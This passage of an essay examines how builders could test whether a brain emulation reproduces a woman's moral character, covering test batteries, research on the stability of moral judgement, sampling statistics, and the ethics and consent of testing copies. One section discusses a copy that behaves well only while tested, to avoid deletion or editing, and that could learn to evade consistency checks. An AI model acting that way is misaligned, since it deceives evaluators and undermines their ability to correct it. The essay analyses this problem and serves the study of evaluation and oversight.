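In 2025, Linssen and Koene proposed measuring an emulation's fidelity with a large battery of tests. Some would compare simulated neurons with recordings from living ones on how often they fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others would be standard psychological tests such as the N-back task, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a set number of steps earlier. Builders could add tests of the original's memories and professional skills.

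The copy's results should match the original's, whether or not they are good. If a person is dyslexic, Linssen and Koene expect the copy to be dyslexic too. By the same standard, a copy that gave more to charity than the original did would be as inaccurate as one that gave less by the same amount.

Builders could also test how much the copy's behaviour depends on their technical choices. A computer advances a simulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, the simulated neurons can fire in synchrony when they shouldn't. Linssen and Koene suggest running versions with different settings and comparing them. If halving the time step changed how often the copy kept lost wallets, its apparent character would partly be a result of the simulation's settings.

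Linssen and Koene think that a comprehensive battery of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. Nobody knows which tests an emulation needs or what score would be adequate. They advise testing straight after the upload, before a new life changes the copy. But the shock of losing one's body might be greatest then, so early testing wouldn't fully separate copying errors from natural reactions to that loss. Builders could reduce the shock by waking the copy in a simulation of its own bedroom and not telling it what had happened, but that would be a serious deception.

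The battery contains very little about morals. Linssen and Koene name specific tests for memory, attention, planning and even mystical experience, but they cover social cognition and prosocial behaviour in one sentence and name no test for either. A copy of someone like EVR, who reasoned well but behaved disastrously, could do well on most of the battery.

### A programme in five stages

A fuller programme for the woman might look like this.

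| Stage | What builders record while she is alive | How they test the copy | What a match would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and circuits | Brain activity at rest and in response to faces, voices and mild discomfort | Simulated recordings from the same places | Whether the activity leads to the right behaviour |
| Bodily and emotional responses | Heart rate, sweating, hormones and sleep; how long she takes to calm down after an insult | The same measures, with a simulated body | Whether it acts on what it feels |
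| Moral judgements | Verdicts on several hundred dilemmas, repeated over months | New dilemmas of the same kinds | Whether it lives by its verdicts |
| Costly choices | Real choices between her own gain and someone else's, some made when she thinks she is alone | Similar choices, with something the copy values at stake | Rare or extreme situations |
| Conduct over months | Promises, lapses and amends, from diaries and people who know her | The same, in a fairly ordinary life | Changes over many years, or with great power |

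Some tests come first partly because they need few resources and partly because builders can run many of them on small pieces of the model. If a simulated patch of cortex responds wrongly to serotonin, builders can correct it before they create a whole copy that might suffer from the mistake.

Builders should compare the copy's bodily and emotional responses with the woman's own day-to-day variation. Suppose her heart speeds up by an average of 12 beats a minute when she hears a stranger crying, with a standard deviation of 4. If the copy's heart speeds up by 10, that is half a standard deviation below her average, which would be normal for her on any one day.

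But the builders shouldn't pass or fail each measure separately. Suppose the copy is half a standard deviation low on each of 25 emotional responses. If the measures vary independently and the builders know her averages well, chance would typically move the copy's average result by only

1/√25 = 0.2 standard deviations

A shortfall of 0.5, two and a half times as large, would suggest a systematic error that dulls all the copy's emotions, even though the copy had passed every test.

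### How often people repeat their own moral judgements

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, on a seven-point scale. They repeated the survey six to eight days later, changing the characters' names to make the stories less recognizable. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, switching between approval and disapproval. More than half of participants did this at least once.

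People's answers to dilemmas of this kind do not seem unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared them with answers to two standard moral questionnaires and found similar stability.

A third round with 241 of the participants gives little support to the idea that people changed their ratings because they had thought of better reasons. Someone who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, whereas a considered change of mind should usually last. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the scenarios had changed their mind about any of them.

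People's general tendencies are steadier than their individual answers. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults twice and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of answers. In two further experiments, 130 and 327 people each made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect utilitarian answers. The contexts affected individual judgements, but people who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be more utilitarian in the rest, and their combined answers were almost perfectly consistent.

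Builders should therefore question the woman many times. If a single answer has a test-retest correlation of r and its fluctuations are random, the average of her answers on k occasions has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.66, five occasions give a reliability of 0.91, and ten give 0.95.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, and whether they had committed violent crimes. The researchers analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, and people changed their answers to these 6–20% of the time on average, mostly when the choice involved more trade-offs.

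The researchers also estimated how heavily each person weighed each feature, using an equation of this form:

ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = Σ β(A's value − B's value)

The sum runs over all eight features, each with its own β. If the woman's β for dependent children is 0.5 and patient A has two more children than B but is otherwise the same, the odds that she chooses A are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. For a copy with a β of 0.3, they would be about 1.8 to 1. Both would usually choose A, so the builders would learn almost nothing from a few matching answers, but with several hundred comparisons they could detect that the copy cared less about the children.

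When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Carelessness alone would not explain this, because it should make sessions a day apart differ as much as sessions a week apart. Some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for example by considering fewer features. The builders should therefore take some of the woman's measurements shortly before the scan. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants made similar choices on ten occasions over two weeks, and the same schedule would be practical here.

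### What people say and what they do

A copy could give the same answers as the woman and still treat people differently, because answers to imaginary dilemmas are a poor guide to behaviour. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that a person in another room was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, they could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel it. At the end, they could multiply their remaining money by up to ten. They watched the shocks on a video feed, which the researchers had recorded beforehand with an actor.

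Another 26 people read a description of the same situation and said, on average, that they would keep £1.53 of the £20. Those who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would be less willing to hurt someone when the choice was real.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the groups were small and the written version involved one decision instead of 20. In a second experiment, people who were given more detail about the imaginary situation gave answers closer to real behaviour. Detailed hypothetical questions are therefore better than less detailed ones, but even if the copy and the woman both said they would keep £1.53, the builders would know only that the two described themselves in the same way.

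Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a trolley-type dilemma in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They first had students judge ten imaginary dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students only imagined the scene.

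Students who only imagined the decision were twice as likely to leave the button alone as those who faced it. More importantly for testing a copy, students' answers to the ten dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the real button, though the answers did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision.

Moral judgements may still be connected with behaviour. Each student made only one real choice, which is such a noisy measure of character that a modest connection could easily be missed. Some students may also have suspected that the shocks were fake. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that they had already published comparisons of real and imaginary trolley problems, and that Bostyn's version replaced the human victims with mice.

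The brain also seems to handle real and imaginary choices somewhat differently. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012) reports that the two involve different neural mechanisms, and that in real decisions, separate parts of the prefrontal cortex were linked to selfish and unselfish choices. A modelling error might therefore change how a copy behaves when it has something to lose without changing its answers to questionnaires.

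### Testing choices that cost something

To compare choices that involve a sacrifice, the builders would need the copy to have something to lose. They could use the experiment from the citalopram study, in which people chose between more money for themselves and fewer shocks for a stranger. But a copy with no rent to pay might care less about money than the woman did, and would then seem kinder than she was.

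A ratio could correct for this. People on placebo in that experiment wanted about 1.26 times as much money to give the stranger a shock as to take one themselves. If money were worth half as much to a copy, both amounts would double, but the ratio would stay the same. The correction works only if a simulated shock hurts the copy as much as a real one hurt the original.

The builders would also need to see what she does when she thinks nobody is watching. With her general permission, they could spend a year arranging small temptations without warning her of each one. A shop assistant might give her too much change, or a colleague might credit her with work she hadn't done. They should record whether she puts things right after a lapse, and how long that takes, so that they can later test the copy's moral equilibrium.

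Over the following months, the copy would need people to deal with and promises to keep. The builders could compare how it treated someone who could do nothing for it with how the original had treated such people. After that, faulty learning and new circumstances would make the copy drift from the original, so the record of her earlier life would become a less useful standard.

### A judge who cannot tell them apart

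A fixed set of tests can detect only the differences its designers thought of. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano suggested a more open-ended standard, which is that a judge should find it hard to tell the model's responses from the original's when both receive the same inputs. The judge should be about as capable as the model's builder, and the builder should try to fool the judge.

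For the woman, the judge might be a team that included her husband, a psychologist and a powerful AI system. They could invent new questions and follow up on anything that seemed odd. Christiano thought a powerful judge could probably learn to spot any difference that mattered, but he expected Yudkowsky to think this was far too hard to rely on.

The judge could often identify the copy from clues unrelated to its character. The copy might mention that its fingers felt numb, or that it missed eating. The judge would have to ignore such clues and decide whether the copy's character had changed, so someone would still have to define which differences count as a change in character.

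A bigger problem is that the original would be dead. The builders could hide some of her records from the people adjusting the model and let the judge compare those records with the copy's behaviour. But suppose she once told an interviewer that she had forgiven her sister. The judge could ask the copy why, but would have no answer from the original to compare with the copy's.

The judge might also never see the situation that matters. Suppose the copy differs from the woman only on the day after a close relative dies, and that 1 day in 1,000 is like this. If the judge sees 100 days chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals the difference is

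1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Otherwise the judge has to guess, so it will identify the copy correctly at most about 55% of the time. The judge could do better by telling the copy that its mother had died, but that would be cruel, and the judge would also need a record of how the woman behaved after a death in her own family.

Christiano considered letting the judge see measurements from inside the simulated brain but doubted they would help much. They could help the judge check the copy's motives if the builders had recorded the woman's brain while she returned wallets for different reasons.

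### How many trials would be enough?

The woman's own record would often limit the comparison more than the copy's would. If she returned 18 of 20 planted wallets, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and running the copy thousands of times would not narrow that range. To have an 80% chance of telling a return rate of 90% from one of 80%, the builders would need about 200 wallets for her and 200 for the copy, and she would surely notice finding that many.

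For acts that she would practically never commit, such as emptying a sick friend's bank account, the builders can simply count how often the copy does them. If the copy has a probability p of doing so on each independent trial, the chance that it never does in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

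If a copy had 3,000 chances to rob someone during testing and never did, its builders could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 0.1%. That may still be too high, because at a rate of 0.1%, a copy with ten such chances a day would rob someone about four times a year.

The trials also have to be independent. If the builders start a copy 3,000 times from the same saved state and show it the same bank account, they are mostly repeating one trial. If the simulation contains no randomness, they are doing nothing else. Suppose they run m trials from each saved state, and the results of any two of those trials have a correlation of ρ. Then n trials are worth roughly

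n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| How the builders arrange 3,000 trials | Correlation within a state | Equivalent independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent states, one trial each | None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 states, 100 trials each | 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 30 states, 100 trials each | 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| One state, 3,000 trials | 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
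| One state, 3,000 identical trials | 1 | 1 | 95% |

The correlations are invented, and builders who saw no failures could not estimate the real ones from the results. They could make the trials more independent by varying the temptation and by saving the copy on many different days, when it was tired, cheerful or worried. But all the saved states would still share the same brain and most of the same memories. If the copy would steal only from someone who had humiliated it, trials without humiliation could not reveal that fault.

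### A copy that knows about the tests

A copy that expected its builders to delete or edit it for bad behaviour would have good reason to behave well until the tests were over. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) compares this to a prisoner who follows the rules out of self-interest, not because he shares the prison's aims.

Even a perfectly faithful copy might behave better when it knows it is being tested. The original would probably return every wallet she found during a week when she knew researchers were watching. Her behaviour in tests she knew about is therefore comparable only to the copy's behaviour in tests it knows about. Even then, the copy has more to fear, because a bad result could end its existence, while she risked embarrassment.

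Linssen and Koene note that psychologists can design tests to detect inconsistent or exaggerated answers. Such tests may catch a careless liar, but a copy with months to prepare could learn to answer consistently.

The builders could use saved states to measure the acting more directly. They could start many pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair starting from the same saved state, and tell the copy in only one of them that it was being tested. If the copy returned 98% of wallets when told and 85% when not, the difference would show how much it changed its behaviour for an audience. The builders would then compare the 85% with the woman's record from times when she thought she was alone. But a copy that knows it is an emulation may suspect a test at any moment, so it might also be acting when it hasn't been told.

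Recordings of the copy's simulated brain might reveal that it was planning to deceive, but only if researchers had learned to recognise such plans. A copy that honestly believed it was kind, and had never faced the situation in which it would be cruel, would show no insincerity in the recordings.

### Faulty copies may come first

Thorough testing takes time, and competitors may not wait. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) warned that gradual progress might produce useful but unstable or inhuman emulations before trustworthy ones. These might resemble people with amnesia and brain damage, and their makers might have altered them repeatedly to improve their work. A company or state that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous advantage, and a longer delay would make it more likely that someone would deploy the faulty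 ones widely. Shulman suggested that people closely supervise untrustworthy emulations while using their work to develop trustworthy ones sooner.

The five-stage programme would cause this kind of delay because the copy must spend months dealing with living people, and running it faster would not shorten that time. Under pressure, those running the programme would probably skip the tests of costly choices and long-term conduct, which are the most likely to catch a copy that says the right things but behaves badly.

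### What the tests could do to the copy

Testing whether a copy feels fear or guilt means trying to make it feel them. Nobody can currently tell whether it would feel anything, so the builders would have to decide how to treat it without knowing.

This problem would arise with animals first. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with living ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse. On this approach, researchers who paced an emulated mouse's heart to make it anxious would need the same kind of justification as if the mouse were alive.

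Bradley and Saad use an imaginary emulation called Emma to describe how much worse human tests could be. The company that makes her builds her from scans of thousands of people and wants to be sure she will never act against humanity. It deceives her into thinking she has escaped, then gives her what look like chances to copy herself or destroy her enemies. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.

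Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs Emma, including suffering, deception, surveillance, confinement and destruction. The company might reply that it can make up for the harm by giving her a pleasant life afterwards. They answer that a later benefit doesn't cancel a wrong and can't help the earlier versions of Emma that the company deleted. They think developers should deal with these problems before creating such beings, though they don't claim that ethical testing is impossible.

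Checking a copy against its original is less sinister than this, because the aim is to match someone's existing values, not install new ones. But many of the same wrongs could occur. If the builders need 500 attempts to copy the woman accurately and delete each failed copy, they may have killed 499 people, most of whom had her childhood memories.

The number of trials needed makes the conflict worse. A clean record of 3,000 independent trials might require frightening or tempting a copy 3,000 times. The copy would remember all of it unless the builders kept resetting it, in which case they would be erasing its experiences as well as causing them.

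The builders could avoid some of this harm by storing failed copies instead of deleting them, so that someone might repair and restart them later if the copies wanted that. They could also test copies with small temptations, such as being given too much change at a shop, far more often than with terror or grief. They might have to accept that they don't know what a copy would do in extreme situations and limit its power accordingly, as we already do with new colleagues.

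### Who could consent?

The woman could agree to the tests before her scan. The copy should be made only with her consent, since it will have her memories and secrets. But if the copy is a different person, she would be agreeing to tests on somebody else. The copy would remember saying yes, but it might not agree once it was the one being tested.

So the builders should ask for the copy's consent too, and let it stop a test. In Bostyn's experiment, one student withdrew on learning what the dilemma involved and still received full credit. A copy would need a similar guarantee that refusing a test would not lead to its deletion. It would also need somewhere to live if it refused every test.

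The copy's agreement to the tests would be most convincing before the builders had changed anything. Bradley and Saad object to consent that depends on earlier deception and brainwashing. If the builders had edited the copy, its enthusiasm for the tests would be poor evidence of real consent, and so would its gratitude for the edit. A modelling error could also make a copy agree too easily, for example by weakening its fear. Someone independent of the company should therefore be able to stop the tests even if the copy is willing to continue.

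Unannounced tests are harder to reconcile with consent, because they fail if the copy knows about them. The woman and her copy could each agree to some staged events over the next few months and rule out certain kinds. She might allow a planted wallet, for example, but not a fake message from her daughter. The copy would then be a little suspicious throughout, but the woman was too during the year of small temptations, which makes the comparison fairer.

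### Should builders correct inherited faults?

If the tests show that the copy loses its temper with the husband as often as the woman did, that is a success by Linssen and Koene's standard, just as it would be if a dyslexic person's copy had trouble reading. If the builders removed the temper, the husband might be happier, but the copy would no longer have her moral dispositions. If the same circuits made her angry at injustice, the builders might unintentionally remove that anger too.

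Checking whether the copy is accurate is therefore separate from deciding whether to change it. That decision should normally belong to the copy, as it would have belonged to the original. If the original was dangerous, the builders could refuse to run a copy or limit what it could do. Either would be better than secretly making a swindler's copy honest and telling his family that he had survived.

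Correcting a copying error seems easier to justify. If the woman felt guilty about the old man's money and the copy doesn't, restoring the guilt would make the copy more like her. But the copy might object. After a few weeks, it may have its own plans and friendships and not want to start feeling guilty. The longer it has been running, the more the correction would resemble changing a person against their will. The builders could instead correct the model, start a new copy from the original scan, and let the existing copy keep running unchanged, though they would trust it less if its fault made it a risk to others.

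EVR would be a harder case. His family would probably prefer a copy of the man he was before the tumour, and he might too. But a scan made after the operation couldn't show the tissue surgeons had removed, so the builders would have to fill the gap with circuits modelled on other people's brains. The copy might keep its job and its marriage, but part of its conscience would come from those people instead of from EVR.
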